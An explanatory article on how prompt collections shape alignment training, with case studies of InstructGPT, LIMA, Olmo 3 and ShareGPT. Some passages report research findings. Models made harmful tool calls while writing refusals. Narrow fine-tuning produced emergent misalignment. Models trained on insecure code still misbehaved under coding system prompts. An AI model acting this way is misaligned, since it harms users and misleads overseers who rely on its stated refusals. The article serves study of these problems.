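# Gaps in Human-Written Prompt Collections for AI Alignment, and Methods for Filling Them

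## How prompts shape a model's training, and what a gap in them is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. If it is given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy instead of answering. Alignment training turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions, avoids falsehoods and declines to help with serious harm.

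All of that training uses prompts. A prompt is the input a model responds to. It can be a one-line question or a whole conversation so far, along with any documents and software tools the model can use. A prompt collection is the set of prompts, without the responses, that developers use to train or test a model's behavior. Many of these prompts come from crowdworkers, researchers, or labelers (people AI companies pay to write prompts and to write or compare responses). People write about what occurs to them, so their collections leave out tasks and circumstances that a model later encounters. Researchers are studying how much this matters and whether adding more prompts, from people or from other models, fixes the problem.

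### From demonstrations to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) laid out the training sequence that most later recipes build on. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

The sequence begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers write a good response to each prompt, and the model trains to imitate those responses. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers mask the prompt, so that only the response counts toward the error that training reduces and the model learns to answer queries rather than produce them. The prompt sets the circumstances in which a given response is the right one. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

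Writing good responses is slow, and people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either. So for a further set of 33,000 prompts the model produced several responses each, and labelers ranked between four and nine of them at a time. The result is preference data: prompts with two or more responses and a judgment of which is better. It trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, training minimizes

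$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. Give the reward model a kind of prompt that no labeler ever judged and it will still return a number, but that number is an extrapolation.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this, with no human responses or rankings attached. The prompts are the only new data the developers supply at this stage.

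Recipes have since grown much larger. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that uses about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs, and 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. For several newer models, developers first train separate specialist models in different domains, then combine their skills. Machine-written responses have largely replaced human ones in SFT, but Lambert lists writing prompts among the main remaining uses of human data, because prompts set the mix of topics on which a model trains.

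### What the objective leaves out

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, write the goal of RLHF in a form that makes the role of the prompts easy to see. With their fixed prompt set shortened to $D$, it amounts to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\bar r(x)-\beta\,k(x)\,\big],$$

where the average reward on a prompt and the model's movement away from its starting point are

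$$\bar r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad k(x)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the probabilities it assigns to all possible responses to the prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The average in $\bar r(x)$ is over responses $y$ drawn from the model, each of which has a score $r(x,y)$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward odd responses that the reward model overrates. The average in the first formula, $x\sim D$, is over prompts drawn from the collection.

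Now write $J(x)$ for $\bar r(x)-\beta\,k(x)$, everything inside the brackets of the first formula. If $D$ holds $N$ prompts, training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i), \qquad\text{while the developer would like to maximize}\qquad \sum_{x} p(x)\,J(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of real use that consists of prompt $x$. These shares make up the deployment distribution: the mix of prompts a model receives from real users, with the frequency of each kind. A prompt outside $D$ contributes to the developer's sum and not to the training sum. Its direct weight in training is exactly zero, however common or dangerous it may be. The same holds for the KL penalty, which ties the model to its starting point only on prompts in $D$. Elsewhere the formula neither rewards a good response nor restrains a drift toward a bad one. Behavior there does change, because a single set of parameters produces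 the responses to every prompt, but it changes as a by-product. Zheng and colleagues accordingly hold that a model's real-world performance depends strongly on the quality and diversity of $D$, and they argue that $D$ should adapt to the model's current weaknesses.

Tests have the same structure as training, and a little arithmetic shows what follows. Suppose that 90% of a model's use is chat, where it fails 0.1% of the time, and that 10% is tool use, where it fails 5% of the time. The true failure rate is

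$$0.9\times 0.1\% + 0.1\times 5\% = 0.09\%+0.5\% = 0.59\%.$$

A test made only of chat prompts gives a failure rate of 0.1%, about a sixth of the true rate. About 85% of all failures come from the untested tenth of use, so eliminating every chat failure would lower the true rate only to 0.5%.

### Task types, situations and difficulty

What a collection omits may be a type of task, a situation, or a level of difficulty, and these call for different remedies.

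Missing task types are the easiest gaps to notice. A collection might have many questions and classification exercises but no requests to rewrite a letter or plan a trip. Someone with a list of tasks can check which ones have no prompts and commission prompts for them.

Situations are harder, since a situation includes everything around the task: how long the conversation has run, which language it is in, who the user is, and what tools the model has. "Summarize this email" is a routine request in a chat window. If the model can also send mail, and the email contains a stranger's instructions to forward the inbox, the same request poses a different problem. Tools have received the most attention lately. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare how models handle unsafe requests in chat and when they can call tools, and found that the chat refusal rate was a poor guide to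 tool-call safety. In some cases, the model's behavior differed between the two settings for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls in its experiments came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn, so anyone grading only the text would have missed them.

The gap in difficulty arises when the model already handles every prompt. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, say sixteen, and reinforces those that did better than the rest. If all sixteen are right or all sixteen are wrong, none did better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert notes that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A reward model gives finer scores than right or wrong,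 so with one, the training signal presumably weakens rather than disappearing. Unlike a missing task or situation, this gap depends on the model, so a later model may learn little from a collection that challenged its predecessor.

Rare situations raise a separate question, which is whether sheer numbers will catch them. Take a situation that arises once in 10,000 conversations. The probability that $n$ prompts drawn at random from real use include it at least once is

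$$1-\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{n}.$$

If a situation arises in one of every 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of including it at least once. For 30,000 prompts, roughly the number in InstructGPT's RLHF stage, the chance is 95%, but the sample would contain only about three examples on average, which is few for training. In a service with a million conversations a day, the situation would arise about 100 times daily.

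The formula assumes, though, that prompts are drawn at random from real use, and people writing prompts at a desk don't sample that way. If a situation never occurs to the writers, the chance that any given prompt includes it is zero, and $1-(1-0)^n$ is zero for every $n$. Paying the same people for ten times as many prompts improves the odds of covering a situation only if they sometimes think of it.

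### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the extent to which a prompt collection includes the tasks, situations and difficulties that the model will meet in use. Researchers cannot measure it directly, because nobody has a list of everything a model will meet, so they use substitute measures.

The oldest way to find gaps is to sort prompts into a taxonomy and count them. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers assign prompts to ten use cases, including generation (45.6%), open question answering (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%) and summarization (4.2%), with 3.5% labeled "other". The counts are easy to read and act on, but they cover only what the taxonomy has categories for. Those ten categories describe tasks, so a collection could look complete even if every prompt were a short, easy request written in English by an adult.

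Counting pairs of verbs and objects ("write story", "explain concept") doesn't require choosing categories beforehand. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the most common pairs in a set of machine-written prompts as a sign of its breadth. But this method counts "send email" as one pair whether the model drafts a message for someone to copy or sends it unsupervised.

Word-overlap measures calculate how much a prompt repeats the wording of others. Self-BLEU, for instance, compares short runs of words in each new text with those in all the earlier ones. Related measures assess the richness of the vocabulary. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on each of 53 training sets of 10,000 examples and checked whether sets that scored as more diverse produced better models. The two vocabulary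 measures correlated weakly and negatively with performance, at −0.27 and −0.30. Nearly all instruction data uses a wide vocabulary, so these measures hardly separate good sets from poor ones.

Measures based on embeddings do better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. This makes it possible to measure how widely a collection spreads. In the Llama experiments of Yang and colleagues, measures of this kind correlated with performance at between 0.68 and 0.86, and their own new measure reached 0.97. The older measures were less consistent on a second model, Qwen 2.5, where the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.76. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on datasets in which they controlled the number of categories, how evenly the items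 fell among them, and how far apart the categories lay. The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs of texts, was weaker than several alternatives, and its results changed with the embedding model.

An embedding also reflects only what its model encodes and what the researchers feed into it. Yang and colleagues computed distances from at most the first 256 tokens (word fragments) of each example, a sensible way to keep long texts from dominating. As a result, two conversations that first differ on the twentieth turn can look identical. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that neither word overlap nor embedding distance reliably showed whether two solutions to a mathematics problem took different approaches. The benchmarks behind those encouraging correlations, MT-bench and AlpacaEval, are also sets of chat prompts, so a diversity score that predicts results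 on them perfectly could still fail to predict how well a model uses tools.

A more basic limitation is that most of these measures compare the prompts in a collection with one another, and a varied collection can still miss much of what users do. Comparing the collection with user logs addresses this directly, and where logs exist they are probably the best evidence available. However, logs record only what people ask of the current model. Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI asked labelers to write the first InstructGPT prompts because customers seldom sent instruction-like prompts to GPT-3. GPT-3 was bad at following instructions, so its logs contained few of the requests that soon became the ordinary way to use such a system.

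### Why a gap in prompts need not be a gap in behavior

A model can behave well on prompts that have zero weight in its training objective, because training on some prompts changes its responses to others, often for the better. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was English and very little of it concerned code, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. If models always generalized this well, most gaps would be harmless and filling them would be wasted effort.

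*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions behind current alignment training. The first is that good behavior carries over to new real-world situations. The second is that it carries over to new scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it act. Either assumption could hold without the other, and both are empirical questions.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models dispatched trading ships under a fictional charter of seven clauses, but the fine-tuning prompts gave chances to demonstrate only five. The models learned those five fully. On the two missing clauses, GLM-4.5-Air complied 19% of the time, while an otherwise similar version first trained on a large set of documents covering all seven clauses complied 53% of the time. For a smaller model,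 Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%. Low compliance is unsurprising in the models that had never been trained on the two clauses. It is more telling that the models trained on the documents still broke those clauses roughly half the time or more.

Training seems to affect a model's behavior less on prompts that are farther from the training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied models that behave badly on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful material such as bad medical advice. The bad behavior spread less to test prompts that were farther from the training prompts in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged prompts in groups and reported the best-performing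 layer of each model, but the same comparison on models without the harmful training gave only −0.07. The result suggests, but doesn't show, that good behavior weakens with distance in the same way.

Direct evidence on whether good behavior carries over to situations outside the training data is mixed. In a pilot in *Before Retrieval Begins*, fine-tuning on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, carried over to tool use in three cases and left the tested harmless behavior intact. The same method did not transfer cleanly to every model, and each result comes from a single training run. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took models that had become broadly misaligned from training on insecure code and fine-tuned them on ordinary helpful chat. With more chat data, the models misbehaved less on the standard test questions. But even with the most chat data, they still misbehaved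 when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) set up a coding task, so a developer who ran only the standard questions would have missed the problem.

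## InstructGPT: prompts written by labelers and prompts sent by customers

OpenAI published how many prompts labelers wrote and how many customers sent at each stage of InstructGPT's training. This makes InstructGPT a good case for checking whether paid labelers write the prompts, as accounts of alignment training often assume.

### Why labelers wrote the first prompts

Customers using GPT-3 through OpenAI's API seldom sent instructions. They mostly submitted the beginning of a text for the model to continue. Ouyang and colleagues give illustrative examples, such as "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." A model trained on prompts like that would have had few examples of instructions such as "Suggest some names for a boy."

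So OpenAI asked its labelers for three kinds of prompts:

- **Plain:** labelers made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied.
- **Few-shot:** they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative.
- **User-based:** they wrote prompts for uses that people had described when applying to join the API's waitlist.

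To protect applicants' privacy, a separate labeler read the waitlist applications and wrote vague, high-level versions of the tasks. The other labelers worked only from these versions, which probably also left out much of what was unusual about the applications.

OpenAI released the first model trained on this material in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, where OpenAI told them that it might train on their prompts. From then on, most new prompts came from customers. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, kept at most about 200 prompts from each organization, and filtered personal information out of the training set.

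### Who wrote the prompts at each stage

Ouyang and colleagues report these numbers of training prompts:

| Stage | From labelers | From customers | Labelers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 89% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 0% |

Surveys of the field tend to describe only the prompts for supervised fine-tuning (the first row). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) says that OpenAI fine-tuned its models on instructions "annotated by a diverse group of human users". *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists InstructGPT under manual annotation, with other "expert-created or crowdsourced instructions". These descriptions are nearly right for supervised fine-tuning but wrong for the later stages. Across all three stages, labelers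 supplied about 23% of the prompts, counting a prompt twice if OpenAI used it at two stages.

Even the 89% overstates how many separate ideas the labelers contributed. When a labeler wrote an instruction with $K$ worked examples, OpenAI turned it into $K$ training prompts, each asking for the answer to one example and showing the other $K-1$ with their answers. An instruction with eight tweets became eight prompts. The average lengths are consistent with this. Labelers' prompts averaged 437 tokens and the responses to them 38, while customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens and the responses 88.

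The common claim seems to confuse supplying prompts with judging responses. Labelers wrote the model responses for fine-tuning and ranked the responses for the reward model, regardless of who supplied the prompt, so their judgment affected what counted as a good answer at both stages. But the reinforcement learning prompts all came from customers, so a task that no labeler thought of could enter training if a customer asked for it.

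The labelers' choices still affected the last stage indirectly. The KL penalty kept the final model close to the fine-tuned one. Customers were also using an earlier version trained on labelers' prompts. People tend to use a tool for what it already does well, so the labelers' prompts may have influenced the ones customers sent.

### What customers asked for, and what was still missing

Labelers sorted the API prompts in the reward model's dataset into ten use cases:

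| Use case | Share | Use case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Summarization | 4.2% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Classification | 3.5% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Other | 3.5% |
| Chat | 8.4% | Closed question answering | 2.6% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Extraction | 1.9% |

Closed questions, unlike open ones, come with a text that contains the answer. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in research datasets, make up only about 18% of the total.

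The 96% figure for English came from an automatic classifier, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more because the classifier makes mistakes. The remaining prompts were in at least 20 other languages.

Customers also raised subjects that labelers seem to have avoided. Annotators marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, but only 0.9% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts, which were mostly written by labelers. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed its annotation categories during the project and didn't apply every label to every prompt. Still, the gap is large, and it makes sense that people inventing tasks for an employer would rarely choose upsetting subjects.

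Customers averaged six reinforcement learning prompts each, which implies that there were about 5,200 of them, compared with roughly 40 contractors. They weren't a cross-section of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted people from a waitlist that it had started with its own employees, so the group leaned toward those employees' networks. OpenAI also used only prompts from the Playground, leaving out those that customers' finished products sent.

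One of InstructGPT's failures suggests that customers' prompts also had gaps. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it accepts false premises because few training prompts contained any. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the more than 30,000 customer prompts contained too few false premises to prevent the failure. They proposed having people search for prompts that make the model fail.

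### Why prompt writers miss things

One reason is that a few people often write most of a collection. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets that crowdworkers wrote to test language understanding. Five of the 132 workers on CommonsenseQA wrote about 70% of its questions, and five of the 84 on OpenBookQA wrote about 53%. In MNLI, which was much larger, the top five of 380 workers wrote 22% of some 400,000 examples.

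The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to test whether it could detect differences between these writers' examples. When they added the writer's identity to each example, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. A rise of 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. They then trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On MNLI it scored below 0.5.

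To test how well models handle writers they haven't trained on, Geva and colleagues held back everything by certain writers, trained on the rest, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for five groups of unseen writers. On the other two datasets, it fell for only about half the groups.

The researchers tested whether some writers' questions were simply harder for the model. They took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's held-back examples into the training set. Accuracy rose quickly on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 10 to 20 points, so those questions were not inherently too hard for the model. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, possibly because that dataset is very large and less dominated by a few writers.

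These are test questions rather than requests to an assistant, and BERT is tiny by current standards, so I would not expect drops of the same size in a modern model.

The finding about people is more durable. Their writing habits are strong enough for even a small model to detect, and a collection written by a few people contains only those people's habits.

Fixed categories narrow the range of prompts further. The company Databricks had its employees write Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 prompts and responses. According to Wang and colleagues, the employees wrote in eight categories, seven of which came from the InstructGPT paper. Those seven describe what OpenAI's early customers wanted, and any other kind of prompt had to go in the eighth, which was free-form.

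Writers also imitate the examples in their instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets whose instructions typically contained about eight examples. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples. On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of what crowdworkers wrote. In one task about how long events last, all three examples used "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions crowdworkers wrote.

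That might simply be the normal way to ask about duration. So Parmar and colleagues collected questions from ten graduate students in language processing, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 38% of the questions written without examples and 68% of those written with them. In a second task, "what is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. The examples also cut the number of distinct patterns from 10 to 4 in the first task and from 9 to 5 in the second. The experiment was small and didn't use crowdworkers, but it is good evidence that examples cause some of the repetition. Ordinary English probably accounts for some of it too, since "how long" appeared in 38% of the questions even without examples.

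The same researchers tested whether this repetition hurts models. When they trained only on questions that fit the pattern, scores on other questions were 24.5% lower on average for the smaller models and 8.3% lower for the larger ones. With the full training sets, the gaps shrank to 7.1% and 2.6%. The effect was strongest on DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers in a passage. A model trained only on questions like "how many field goals" scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. Adding other kinds of questions to the training set raised the second score to 78.9. Adding prompts worked here, but the researchers knew exactly which kind was missing.

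Prompt writers usually don't know where a model is weak. The labelers who wrote InstructGPT's first prompts had no InstructGPT to try them on, so they couldn't focus on its weaknesses.

### LIMA's thousand prompts

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform after training on a small but varied collection. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Of the prompts, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for story ideas and 50 from a research dataset. The researchers wrote the other 200, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends.

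Human judges found the model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of the test prompts, and tended to prefer them to those of a similar model trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate comparison using a smaller model, training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions gave better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow titles, which all ask how to do something. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that variety matters more than volume.

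The test prompts were not very independent of the training prompts, though. A second group from the same research team wrote 230 of the 300, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the two groups had been in close contact and that their shared assumptions are visible in the data. Geva and colleagues had recommended using different writers for training and testing, but this only partly solves the problem when the writers have the same interests. Of 50 test prompts that the LIMA team examined, 43 had a training example in a related format. The model failed on six of the 50, and on four of 20 prompts that had no such example. With samples this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

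The model was weaker where the team had written few prompts. Only 13 training prompts were toxic or malicious. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The training set also had no conversations of more than one exchange. The model could still hold a coherent conversation, and adding 30 handwritten dialogues to fill this gap greatly improved its ability to do so.

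### What recent open models train on

Most companies don't publish the contents of their training mixes, so the best recent evidence comes from open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and lists the source of every set of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, used 2,152,112 prompts. The paper doesn't divide them by who wrote them, but what is known about the source datasets allows a rough division:

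| Origin | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logged conversations with a chatbot (WildChat) | 302,406 | 14% |
| People writing for a dataset (Aya, OpenAssistant) | 107,119 | 5% |
| Research datasets turned into instructions (FLAN, SciRIFF) | 94,538 | 4% |
| Mainly language models | about 662,000 | 31% |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning tasks | 470,454 | 22% |
| Mixed or unclear | about 515,000 | 24% |

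The fourth row includes math and coding problems, attempts to get around safety training, and about 200,000 simulated conversations involving tools. If programs or models also produced most of the puzzles, they wrote at least half of the collection. People writing for a dataset supplied about a twentieth, mostly in Aya, a multilingual collection.

WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations, supplied about 12% of the prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data and 11% of those for reinforcement learning. InstructGPT had used only customer prompts for reinforcement learning.

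The Olmo team also edited the logs heavily. It removed or reduced image requests and excessive greetings, and early on it limited WildChat to 35% of the preference prompts. For reinforcement learning, it kept only English conversations and allowed at most ten mentions of any one fictional character. Before that filter, four characters from the same video game had each appeared about 1,000 times or more in a set of 57,819 samples, so a few enthusiasts can account for many of the real requests in a log.

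Logged prompts still proved useful in an experiment where the team added different kinds of data to a base mix of 100,000 examples. Adding WildChat raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, from 5.8 to 19.2. None of the seven other additions raised it above 6.8. At the preference stage, however, adding more coding prompts lowered scores on coding tests. The team found that the topic of the prompts didn't reliably predict how much the paired responses differed in quality, and the model learns from that difference at this stage.

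The team also filtered prompts by difficulty for its reasoning model. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version answered each prompt eight times, and the team dropped prompts it got right more than 62.5% of the time. This removes easy prompts but doesn't add kinds of prompts that nobody collected.

Other developers now reuse these collections, along with any gaps in them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows Olmo 3's fine-tuning and preference stages and uses the same mix of sources. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses Olmo 3's preference data to build models for Wolof, a West African language. The prompts that the paper classifies as long-context average only about 774 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Language models made them by extending single prompts into conversations, and they make up 3.8% of the data.

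*It's All Training* (2026) goes further by omitting a separate alignment stage. Its models learn to follow instructions from a wholly synthetic pretraining corpus. A 600-million-parameter model trained this way scored 11 to 17 points higher than two models of the same size that had trained on web documents and then on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions. These are small models, and the tests measured knowledge and reasoning rather than safety. With a method like this, coverage depends on the people who design the generator and on what the model it uses tends to write.

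## ShareGPT: what users asked for compared with what datasets contained

OpenAI never released InstructGPT's customer prompts, so outside researchers who wanted to know what people ask of language models had to look elsewhere. One source was ShareGPT, a browser extension that lets people publish their conversations with ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, used it to compare users' requests with the datasets that language researchers had built. (The lead author, Siru Ouyang, is not the Ouyang of the InstructGPT paper.)

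### How the researchers labeled conversations and datasets

The team downloaded about 51,000 English conversations and split the long ones to fit GPT-4's input limit, which gave 94,145 samples. For each sample, GPT-4 named the subject, summarized the request in a sentence, and named the task in its own words rather than choosing from a fixed list. The team showed it a few labeled examples and added new ones when a label became common, which made GPT-4 more likely to reuse labels. It still produced 13,783 different task labels. The team merged these using a thesaurus, a measure of similarity between the summaries, and manual checks, so that labels such as "recipe suggestions" and "cooking tips" would count as the same task.

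Three graduate students checked GPT-4's task labels on 100 random samples, scoring each label 2 for correct, 1 for partly correct or 0 for incorrect. The average was 1.76 and no label was scored incorrect, so about 76% of the labels were fully correct and 24% partly correct. That is accurate enough for broad categories but less reassuring for a task that makes up 2.5% of the samples. The students checked the labels before they were merged into the final categories, so the error rate for those categories was not measured.

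The team started with about 50,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. Removing those without a suitable license left about 16,000. The team then removed datasets that weren't in English, included images or other media, or wouldn't download. Of the 2,911 that remained, more than two thirds were for question answering or text classification, and over 80% drew their text from Wikipedia or news.

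Users, by contrast, almost always wanted free-form text. Help with writing made up 21.3% of the ShareGPT samples and help with code 19.9%. Researchers had studied both for years, and Ouyang and colleagues thought existing coding tests matched much of the coding help users wanted. They found fewer precedents for requests such as simplifying code that already works.

### The six overlooked tasks

The researchers picked out six less common tasks that they considered overlooked, which together account for about 23% of the samples. They judged 20 conversations of each kind by hand, and the last column gives GPT-4's failure rate on them.

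| Task | Share | An example from ShareGPT | GPT-4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% | How Robert Frost uses metaphor in a poem | 50% |
| Evaluation | 4% | Scoring a résumé by the user's own rules | 45% |
| Discussion | 3.8% | Whether to help local or overseas charities | 45% |
| Advice | 3% | Whether to worry about an abusive father | 40% |
| Planning | 2.7% | A route for a road trip in an electric car | 60% |
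| Design | 2.5% | Logo ideas for a company | 65% |

Researchers had already studied analysis, advice and planning, but in much narrower forms. Analysis usually meant classification, such as deciding which of 25 types of risk a financial report describes. Programs that gave advice date back to the 1970s, when they asked doctors fixed questions about bacteria. Planning benchmarks had models arrange blocks.

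The road trip shows the difference. The user was leaving London with a daughter on 3 April. They wanted to reach Nice on the 9th or 10th, stay about three days, and be in Calais on the 15th or 16th for the train back to England. They would drive no more than five hours a day and had to stop to charge the car, but they had decided nothing else.

A typical question-answering item supplies a question and a passage that contains the answer. Here the user supplied only constraints, and they affect one another. Nice to Calais is roughly 12 hours of driving, so at five hours a day the return takes at least three days. Whether the pair have those days depends on when they reach Nice and how long they stay. The model has to recall or look up the distances and charging points, and plan the spare days on the way south, which the user left open. Many different routes would be acceptable, so a grader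 couldn't just compare the response with one stored answer. The grader would have to check each plan against the dates, places and driving limit, and then judge whether it was a good trip.

GPT-4 returned an eight-day tour of the south coast of England, from Brighton to Falmouth and back. The plan kept the driving under five hours a day and mentioned charging, but it never left the country, ignored the dates and got some distances wrong. One plausible explanation is that a model that had learned to plan only by stacking blocks would have had little practice at handling several requirements at once, but the study didn't test this by training a model on planning prompts.

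The failure rates are weak evidence that GPT-4 was especially bad at the overlooked tasks. With 20 cases, a 60% failure rate is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. More importantly, the researchers didn't report failure rates for common tasks, such as drafting an email, for comparison. GPT-3.5 failed more often than GPT-4 on all six tasks, with rates from 55% to 80%, so a better model reduced the failures whether or not anyone had filled the gap in the datasets. Some failures also had little to do with prompts. For example, more design requests in its training would not have enabled GPT-4 to draw a logo.

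### What the comparison supports

ShareGPT users chose which conversations to publish. They presumably shared what was impressive, funny or useful to others, and left out conversations about their health or marriage. People who install a browser extension for a new chatbot are also more likely than most people to write code. The conversations are real, but the proportions in the table reflect what enthusiasts were willing to share in early 2023. Splitting long conversations into several samples also gave extra weight to people who talked to the model at length.

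The comparison is also between shares of datasets and shares of conversations, so a dataset of 500 questions counts as much as one of five million, and a dataset that nobody uses counts as much as a famous one. If only 1% of the 2,911 datasets concerned planning, those 29 could still hold more planning problems than any developer needs. Some of the gap is probably also just a difference in vocabulary, because GPT-4 labeled the conversations freely, while the datasets' task types came from their own metadata, which uses a short list of standard terms. The question about the father is "advice" under the first system, but someone filling in metadata might well call it "question answering".

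The biggest limitation for alignment is that research datasets aren't the prompts developers use to train assistants. Question answering and classification made up about 18% of the customer prompts that OpenAI sorted for InstructGPT, far below two thirds, and research datasets supplied only about 4% of the fine-tuning prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct. ShareGPT had become an alignment collection by the time of the study, since the developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, had trained on the same version. The finding therefore applies most directly to collections made by rewriting research datasets as instructions, and to developers who judged their assistants on academic benchmarks. It doesn't show that two thirds of anyone's alignment prompts were of the wrong kind.

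The evidence better supports the narrower claim that users asked for planning, advice and open-ended evaluation in forms that academic datasets seldom contained. A researcher who relied on existing datasets to learn what people need would have missed these requests.

### What people use models for now

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has since provided much better figures, based on one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations randomly sampled from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model classified the messages, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read them. The team checked the classifiers against human judgments on conversations from WildChat. The sample excludes business accounts, users under 18 and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, but unlike ShareGPT, it doesn't depend on users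 choosing to share their conversations.

The mix of topics changed considerably over a year. The last row is the remainder after the five topics for which the paper gives both figures.

| Topic | July 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Making or analyzing images and other media | 2% | 7% |
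| Everything else | 7% | 11% |

Practical guidance includes tutoring, how-to advice, and plans tailored to the user, such as a workout schedule. It was the largest category in mid-2025, and tutoring alone made up about 10% of all messages. In the ShareGPT analysis, advice and planning each accounted for 3% or less. The categories are too different for a direct comparison, but tasks similar to those that looked marginal in 2023 are now among the main uses. Non-work messages also rose, from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025.

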